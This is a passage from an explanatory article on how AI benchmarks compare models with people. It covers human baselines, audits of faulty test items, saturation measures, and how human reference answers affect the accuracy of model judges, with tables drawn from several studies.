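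Pay and motivation are harder to match. Declerck and colleagues report that the human baselines in SuperGLUE came from people who earned between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour. One SuperGLUE task is a reading test with yes-or-no answers. Its makers don't state the pay, and people got 18.2% of the answers wrong. Low pay may explain some of these mistakes, but nobody tested this by giving the same questions to better-paid people.

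*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for businesses, compares people and models under more nearly equal conditions. Two people attempted each task with the same development environment, simulated client and scoring procedure as the model's agent. They had about four hours and could use an AI coding assistant. The agent scored below the better of the two people on most tasks.

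People in the study could use an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent, so the result doesn't show that unaided people beat models. The study also compares the better of two human attempts with the average of three agent attempts, which gives people a further advantage.

### New questions for both sides

A model's training data may include a test's questions and answers. Declerck and colleagues describe an extreme case in which BART, a language model from 2019, correctly answered 76% of the questions in one dataset that had appeared in its training data, but less than 2% of those where neither the question nor its answer had appeared. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores fell significantly when researchers wrote new problems like those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems.

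But the new questions may be harder, so people should answer both sets. If the model's score falls by ten points and people's score stays the same, the model probably gained those points from familiarity with the old questions. If both scores fall by ten points, the new questions are harder and the drop is not evidence of familiarity.

### An invented audit

This invented case shows how several of these checks work together. Raters compare a model's answers with human references on 200 items, without knowing which is which. They prefer the model's answer on 120 items and the reference on 60, and call the other 20 ties.

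Auditors then check all 200 references for errors, without seeing the model's answers or the raters' verdicts. They find 50 faulty references, and writers who haven't seen the model's answers replace them. The researchers also make the two answers to each item about the same length, and new raters judge all 200 items again.

| | Model preferred | Reference preferred | Ties | Model's share of decided pairs |
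|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judging | 120 | 60 | 20 | 67% |
| Second judging | 80 | 90 | 30 | 47% |

The model's share excludes ties, so it is 120/180 before the audit and 80/170 after it, each with a margin of error of about seven points. The model therefore leads clearly in the first judging, but the second shows no reliable difference.

The references, the lengths and the raters all changed at once, so the totals can't show which change mattered most. It helps to separate the items with new references from the rest. Suppose the results divide like this, with the model's wins first, the reference's second and the ties third:

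| Items | First judging | Second judging | Model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 with their original references | 78 / 57 / 15 | 66 / 65 / 19 | 58% → 50% |
| 50 with new references | 42 / 3 / 5 | 14 / 25 / 11 | 93% → 36% |

On the 150 items, only the lengths and the raters changed, and the model's share fell by about seven points, which could be chance. Its share collapsed on the other 50, so most of its original lead came from the faulty references.

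Whether 67% or 47% is the better figure depends on the question being asked and on why the references were faulty. If the faulty references were, for example, headlines never meant as summaries, their writers weren't attempting the task, and the 47% is fairer. If the faults were slips by people trying their best, those slips are part of normal human performance. The 67% then compares the model with typical human work (apart from any effect of length), and the 47% compares it with work that someone has checked and corrected.

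### Why every item needs a second judgment

Rechecking only the 120 items the model won would lower the model's share even if nothing were wrong, though it would take less work and those are the suspicious items.

Suppose the references stay the same but the raters are slightly inconsistent, so that on a second look they reverse 18 of the model's wins and 18 of its losses. If they judge every item again, the totals remain 120 to 60. If they judge only the model's wins again, the totals become 102 to 78, and the model's share falls from 67% to 57% only because its losses were not rechecked.

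Medical researchers know this problem from testing new diagnostic methods. In discrepancy analysis, they compare a new test with an imperfect older one and use a third test only when the two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against discrepancy analysis because it gives biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* gives it as an example of the bias that arises when researchers establish the truth for only some patients.

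Audits of AI benchmarks often work similarly, because expert time is expensive. For *Jais 3* (2026), an Arabic language model, the developers reviewed every benchmark question that at least one of several strong models had failed. Using several models makes the selection less dependent on any one of them. But if the answer key is wrong and all the models have learned the same wrong answer, nobody reviews that question.

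### An audit of physics tests

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most thorough audits so far. Strong models had done poorly on six physics tests, and the researchers suspected that faults in the tests had lowered their scores. Physicists therefore sorted the models' apparent errors by cause.

| Test | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model wrong |
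|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | – | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | – | 2 |
| All six | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 errors were the model's own. PHYBench mainly needs a better grader, while HLE-Physics mainly needs better questions and answers. In one PHYBench problem, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the answer key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program compares how the formulas are written, so it gave the model's answer no points.

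On four of the tests, the physicists checked only questions on which all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts had counted as wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. HLE-Physics had 202 questions, and the model scored 47.3%. The physicists dropped 86 of them as faulty. If the model had earned no points on those 86, dropping them would by itself raise its score to

$$\frac{0.473 \times 202}{116} = 82\%$$

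The corrected score was 78.7%. Deleting the questions was justified if they were faulty, but the higher score isn't separate evidence that the model is good at physics. Any faulty question the model got credit for stayed in. This bias is probably small here, since a model will rarely match a wrong formula by accident. It could be larger in a multiple-choice test, where a wrong answer key is easier to match.

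The audit of CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, is more convincing. The physicists checked all 50 questions, including those the model had passed. They repaired 29 and dropped only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader.

Repaired questions also need checking. In *BenchMarker* (2026), three language models rewrote flawed multiple-choice questions. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports that the share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the rewritten questions had new flaws. According to the same paper, deleting questions can change a test's content and difficulty, and repairing each question, keeping the same range of topics and rerunning every model provides stronger evidence.

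### How common human baselines are

Most benchmarks give no human score. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. The experts recorded 305 without a human baseline and 146, or about a third, with one. (The two counts add up to slightly more than 445.) Human baselines were somewhat more common among the image benchmarks in the HumanVQA audit, about half of which had one.

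A benchmark doesn't always need a human baseline. A human score adds little if the only question is which of two programs writes code that runs. When a benchmark does include people, readers often can't tell whether the human score differs reliably from the model's. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Existing human baselines are often weak. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and unreported uncertainty.

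SuperGLUE had the same problems years earlier. By 2023, people ranked eighth on its leaderboard, and the best systems beat them on six of the ten tasks. But the models answered every test question, while people answered only a sample, which on most tasks was 100 questions. On one task, where those 100 questions were 3% of the test, people scored 89.0% and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six points, so people may have been just as good as that system.

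Other choices favored people. On most tasks, the human score came from a majority vote of five workers, which can correct individual mistakes. On another task, it was the average of individual scores. SQuAD, a popular reading test, first compared one person's answer with other people's and later switched to a majority vote. A "human score" could therefore reflect the performance of one person or a small group, but each leaderboard showed it as a single number.

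Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing each person's answers, along with how many people answered each question and how the researchers hired, trained and paid them. With the individual answers, anyone can recalculate the human score for one person, the best person or a majority. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report any differences between the test that people took and the one the model took, and to explain why if there is no human baseline.

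### Three conclusions to keep apart

Once the checks are done, a weak human score may mean that the dataset is invalid, that it is valid but no longer useful, or that it is valid and people really are worse than models at the task.

Whether a dataset is valid depends on what researchers want to conclude from it. The captioning metrics of 2015, for example, gave a false picture of how people compared with systems, but they still had some use for comparing systems with each other. So when a human baseline turns out to be unfair, researchers have to withdraw the comparison with people, but they may be able to keep the ranking of models.

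A dataset is used up when it no longer separates the best systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation and measure it without any human score. They take the best model's score s₁, the fifth-best model's score s₅ and the number of questions n, and calculate

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\big(s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)\big)/\sqrt{n}}}$$

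R compares the gap between the two models with the uncertainty of their scores. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with this uncertainty.

Suppose people score 80% on a 400-question test. If the top five models' scores range from 92% to 95%, S is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. If they range from 82% to 95%, S is only 0.18. All five models beat people in both cases, but the test still separates the models well in the second, so a benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models beat people on it.

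Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, but this count depends heavily on how they treat uncertainty. They use the square root of n in the formula so that very large tests don't dominate the results. Using n instead would lower S in the first example from 0.86 to 0.05. When they made this change, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, of which there are five. Their ranking hardly changed, though, so the index is better for finding the most saturated tests than for counting them.

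After the physicists' corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol scored between 87% and 95% on five of the six tests. The repaired questions are better evidence of what the model can do, but they leave less room for a stronger model to score higher. If a test is valid, scores near the maximum can simply mean that models have mastered the task.

The remaining possibility is that people are worse at the task. The evidence for this is strongest when the correct answers don't depend on human opinion. Most people would do badly at multiplying eight-digit numbers in their heads, but their low scores wouldn't be a reason to doubt the test, because a calculator gives the right answers. When the answer key consists of people's judgments, as in the test of supportive remarks, a weak human score is a reason to doubt the key. Expert writing, such as the physicians' answers, falls in between because some parts of an answer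 are right or wrong and others are a matter of judgment.

The conclusion also applies only to people like those who took the test. A model that beats crowdworkers earning $3.60 an hour may still lose to specialists, and a specialist's score is a poor guide to what most people could do.

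## What human references still add to evaluation

A human answer can help grade a model's answer even when raters prefer the model's. Raters might well choose the model's long explanation of stale bread over Ana's short one. But suppose Ben says that bread goes stale because it dries out, and a model judge makes the same mistake. Without a reference, the judge will probably accept Ben's answer and reject Ana's. If the prompt includes Ana's answer as a reference, the judge only has to detect that Ben's answer gives a different cause.

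BLEU and ROUGE reward an answer for sharing the reference's wording. A model judge can ignore the reference's wording and length and use only the fact the judge lacks. So the reference doesn't have to be the best answer, as long as it is right where the judge would go wrong. Rubrics and the verification rules for translations help a judge in much the same way.

### Questions the judge can't answer

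Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this with 160 business and finance questions, written and answered by financial professionals. In one, a customer leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. The question asks how the lease affects her accounts for 2023. The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, so the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. A judge that confuses the $3,000 she has paid with the expense for the year will accept an answer that makes the same mistake.

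The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and six models answered all 200. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting an answer as incorrect if it contained any mistake. The researchers left out the 14% of answers without a clear verdict.

Five of the models also served as judges. In one test, a judge received a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It received each pair in both orders, and if its choice changed, the result counted as a tie. The table gives the judges' agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

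| Judge | Its own answer to the question was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
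| Qwen 2.5 7B | correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If ties are ignored, a judge with a kappa of κ in this test picks the correct answer in (1 + κ)/2 of the pairs. On questions it had itself got wrong, GPT-4o picked the correct answer about 65% of the time without a reference and 92% of the time with a human one. With its own wrong answer as the reference, it was right 58% of the time, little better than chance.

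The set-up somewhat favours the human references. The people who marked the answers could see the human reference, and for the finance questions they were the professionals who had written it. If a reference contains a mistake, the professionals and the judge may both follow it and still agree with each other.

These judges are also old. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and current models would probably answer more. Let s be the share of questions that a judge can answer, g₁ the gain in kappa from a human reference on those questions, and g₀ the gain on the rest. The overall gain is then roughly

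$$s\,g_1 + (1-s)\,g_0$$

For GPT-4o, g₁ is 0.14 and g₀ is 0.53, so the overall gain is 0.26 when s is 0.68. A judge with the same g₁ and g₀ that could answer 95% of the questions would gain 0.16. This estimate is rough because kappas don't average exactly and a stronger judge may have different gains. Benchmark makers also keep moving to harder questions, which lowers s again.

### Correct, wrong and irrelevant references

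Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, to find out what makes a reference useful. The figures combine all five judges and have margins of error between 0.06 and 0.08.

| Reference | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Human answer | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o's answer, which people had marked correct | 0.61 |
| Human answer to a different question | 0.50 |
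| None | 0.46 |
| Human answer with a mistake edited in | 0.21 |

An irrelevant reference made no reliable difference, but a wrong one was much worse than none. When judges accepted an answer that conflicted with a wrong reference, it was occasionally because they noticed the reference's mistake, but more often because they missed the conflict.

Using GPT-4o's correct answers as references gave about two-thirds of the gain that human references gave, and the difference is within the margins of error. So correctness matters more than who wrote the reference. The result also suggests that the benefit of human references didn't come only from the markers having seen them.

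A model's answer still needs checking before it is used as a reference. GPT-4 wrote the standard references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of those references.

Judges also tended to accept incorrect answers more often when they had written those answers themselves. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as the reference, and human references reduced it.

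### Which tasks benefit

Most requests to chatbots don't have a single correct answer. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,258 prompts with human answers across eleven kinds of request. They measured the value of the human answers on 438 of the prompts, each with four pairs of model answers. Four people chose the better answer in every pair without seeing the human answer, so unlike in the finance study, the raters and the judges did not share a reference.

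Adding the human answer to the judge's prompt raised GPT-4's agreement with people by 3.2 percentage points, from 59.4% to 62.6%. GPT-4 Turbo gained 1.6 points and Llama 3.1 70B gained 1.7, but the smallest judge lost 1.9. Lyu and colleagues suspect the smallest judge was too weak to use the extra text. The gains also depended on the kind of request. The table gives the change in percentage points for the three larger judges.

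| Kind of request | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a supplied text | +8.3 | +4.2 | +8.2 |
| Classification | +5.4 | +5.6 | +2.1 |
| Extracting information | +1.5 | +3.1 | +5.9 |
| Reasoning over numbers | +3.3 | +0.7 | +7.0 |
| Summarization | +5.7 | +2.5 | −1.1 |
| Open question | +4.2 | +1.7 | −3.2 |
| Fact checking | +3.5 | +2.8 | −5.0 |
| Combining several documents | +4.8 | −2.0 | +2.5 |
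| Rewriting | +1.5 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| Brainstorming | +0.1 | 0.0 | −2.8 |
| Free writing | −1.0 | −0.8 | +6.2 |

Each kind of request has only about 160 pairs on average, so changes of a few points may be due to chance. But all three judges improved on the first four kinds, which usually have right or wrong answers. None improved noticeably on brainstorming, where one person's list of ideas is little help in choosing between two other lists.

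Lyu and colleagues also had the judges compare the human answers with the models' answers, and every judge strongly preferred the models'. Yet the judges agreed with people more when the reference was a human answer than when it was one from GPT-4 Turbo. So text that a judge ranks low can still improve its judgments. The judges may have disliked only the style of the human answers. The human raters never compared the two kinds of answer, so it is unknown whether people would also have preferred the models'.

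For the final benchmark, Lyu and colleagues chose the best scoring method for each kind of request. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, this combination of methods agreed with people 69.4% of the time, while one person agreed with the majority of the other three 67.0% of the time. But they chose the methods using the same ratings they used to measure agreement, so the 69.4% figure is too high.

### Long answers and translations

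A reference doesn't help much if the judge reads it badly. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 7,323 pairs of paragraph-length answers to 1,618 questions from Chinese examinations and a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. For each pair, judges saw an expert-checked reference and chose one of the answers or a tie. GPT-5 matched the annotators' verdicts 62.5% of the time, compared with 79.9% for a separate group of people with doctorates.

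Every judge had the reference, so the study can't measure how much it helped. It does show how judges go wrong when they have one. For a question about how the police find a fugitive, GPT-4o marked down an answer that mentioned tracking credit cards, on the grounds that the reference calls this ineffective. The reference, as printed in the paper, doesn't mention credit cards. Fan and colleagues classified the mistakes of two judges and found that most came from misidentifying the key points or failing to penalise irrelevant and incorrect material.

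Models also rarely labelled a pair as a tie. GPT-4o identified only 9% of the ties in English and 15% of those in Chinese. Without the tied pairs, its accuracy rises from 57.5% to 63.9%.

The annotators looked for the reference's key points in each answer, so a good point that the reference omits would have earned little credit. For example, if the doctor who leaves out dosing advice wrote the reference, an answer that included that advice could get little credit for it.

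The title of Lavie and colleagues' report on the 2025 translation metrics contest includes the finding that references still help. Language models were best at rating whole translation systems, but three older metrics were best at rating single translations: chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, which, like BERTScore, compares embeddings. All three need human references, which professionals had translated from scratch.

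The result surprised the organisers. References can't fully explain it, because the learned metric COMET-22 also uses them and ranked lower. Translations into the wrong language variant may have contributed. Model judges often scored these translations highly, while a metric like chrF would give them lower scores because they share fewer characters with the reference. Running the same model judge with and without the reference would better isolate the reference's effect.

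### Mixed results on creative writing

In *HoWToBench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison on Chinese texts, including stories, speeches and contracts. They used DeepSeek and Gemini as judges, each with three methods: a plain prompt, a detailed rubric, and Tree-of-Writing, which scores separate aspects of a text and combines the scores using weights that a model chooses for each task. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the judges' and people's scores for whole systems. The last three columns use a model's text as the reference.

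| Judge and method | No reference | Human | DeepSeek-V3 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, plain prompt | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek, rubric | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek, Tree-of-Writing | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemini, plain prompt | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Gemini, rubric | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
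| Gemini, Tree-of-Writing | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

With the plain prompt, a human reference raised DeepSeek's correlation from 0.59 to 0.69 but cut Gemini's from 0.70 to 0.16. Feng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that human references work better than models' texts. Human references give the highest correlation of the four kinds in only two of the six rows of their table, and in one of those the lead is less than 0.01. The average correlation is about 0.60 with each kind of reference, and also without a reference.

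The correlations come from only nine systems, so their 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 0.06 to 0.93 for a correlation of 0.70 and about −0.56 to 0.74 for one of 0.16. The comparison is somewhat more precise than these ranges suggest, because both figures come from the same systems. Still, a few misplaced systems could cause the whole drop. The paper's Kendall correlations imply that Gemini put 8 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order without the reference and 14 with it, while DeepSeek's errors fell from 13 to 8 when it had the reference.

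Poor references probably did not cause Gemini's drop. When experts compared each human text with three models' texts, they chose the human one in 89.5% of cases, and in the rest the researchers used the text the experts preferred as the reference instead. A better explanation may be that a good story contains no fact that settles whether another story is good, so a judge might mark a text down just for differing from the reference.

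### The bias of scoring without references

Leaving out the reference saves money, but the judge then depends entirely on its own idea of a good answer. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, explain the consequences. A reference-free metric M calculates a score from the input x and the output y alone, so for each input there is some output that it scores highest:

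$$y^*(x) = \arg\max_y M(x,y)$$

They argue that scoring an answer with M is much like measuring its similarity to y\*, which takes the place of the missing reference. To test this, they searched for outputs that scored high under three metrics and used them as references for ordinary similarity metrics. For translation, the resulting scores of whole systems had an average correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src scores and 0.92 with COMET-QE scores. For summarization, the average correlation with QuestEval scores was 0.88.

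A metric can give its highest scores to bad outputs. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad *Kater*, which can mean a hangover or a cat. Prism-src gave −0.4 to a translation in which he has "one powerful cat" and −1.6 to the correct human translation (higher is better). In the German–English data, Prism-src scored all but one of the competing systems above the human translation.

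The bias was weaker in COMET-QE, whose developers had trained it on human ratings, including ratings of human translations. But the metric could still be exploited. When the researchers generated several translations and kept the one that COMET-QE rated highest, the output scored 38% higher on COMET-QE than the best contest entry. BLEURT, which uses references, showed no comparable improvement.

The evidence from summaries is weaker. Deutsch and colleagues criticise QuestEval for scoring nearly all models above the human references. But those references were the CNN/DM highlights, which human raters later put below most models' summaries, so QuestEval may have been partly right. The general argument is also limited, because even a perfect judge would score some output highest for every input, and it would be reasonable to prefer answers similar to that output. A reference-free score is misleading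 only to the extent that the outputs the metric scores highest are worse than the answers being evaluated, and reference-based metrics have the same problem when the references are poor.

Later work has found similar preferences in model judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research showing that judges recognise and favour their own text, and a later study linking this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. A judge could therefore also favour text from a different but similar model.

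Combining several judges doesn't necessarily help, because they may share the same bias. In Feng and colleagues' study, the judges' scores correlated with one another at more than 0.5, but two of the judges' scores correlated very poorly with people's. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which proposes a way to combine judges without references, warns that better agreement doesn't mean shared biases are gone.

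### Checking against something else

A judge doesn't need a human reference when it can check the answer another way. Palani and Setlur (2026), in *LEXARA-RF*, evaluate programs that answer questions about data with a chart and a short explanation. Many different charts could correctly show a user's ten most profitable customers, but a reference includes only one or a few of them. LEXARA-RF instead recalculates the figures from the data and checks that the chart uses the correct column, filter and order.

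On 120 responses, 11 of its 13 measures followed human ratings about as well as versions that used references, with no significant difference. But the sample was small, and the researchers estimate that reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 in correlation would take about 400 responses. The measures that recalculated or directly checked something did best, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.74. Those that relied on a model to judge the explanation's insight or coherence reached only 0.42 to 0.52.

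### What each option costs

| What the judge receives | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One human reference | About an hour per finance question, including writing the question | A mistake in it misleads the judge |
| Several references | Another answer per question for each one | Little further gain for model judges |
| A model's draft that a person has corrected | Time to check and repair it | The person may miss mistakes |
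| No reference | Running the judge | The judge's own gaps and biases |
| Data to check against | Writing the checks, then about 4 cents per answer in LEXARA-RF | Covers only what the data can settle |

An hour per question is a lot of time, but the makers of a test spend it only once, because a judge can use the same references for every model. If three professionals had to mark each new model's answers to the 160 finance questions instead, every model would require 480 more verdicts.

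Extra references help model judges much less than they help word-overlap metrics, probably because a model judge can already recognise a correct answer in different words. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 judges with references that strong models had written. The judges' average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference and 82.3% with five. Giving the judges a reference also raised agreement among them from 76.6% to 81.4%. Higher agreement is weaker evidence of better judgment, since a mistake in a shared reference could lead all the judges to the same wrong verdict.

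Correcting a model's draft should take less time than writing an answer from scratch. The finance study suggests that a correct draft is nearly as useful as a human reference, but it compared the two only on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. GPT-4o got about a third of the finance questions wrong, and a person would have to find and fix those mistakes. Reviewers miss some mistakes, as they missed some of the false error marks that Riley and colleagues planted in translation annotations. A corrected draft may also keep the model's style, which could favour that model's other answers.

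To save expert time, test makers could have several strong models answer each question and pay for human references only where the answers differ. But if all the models made the same mistake, such as Ben's about bread, nobody would write the reference that could correct the judge.
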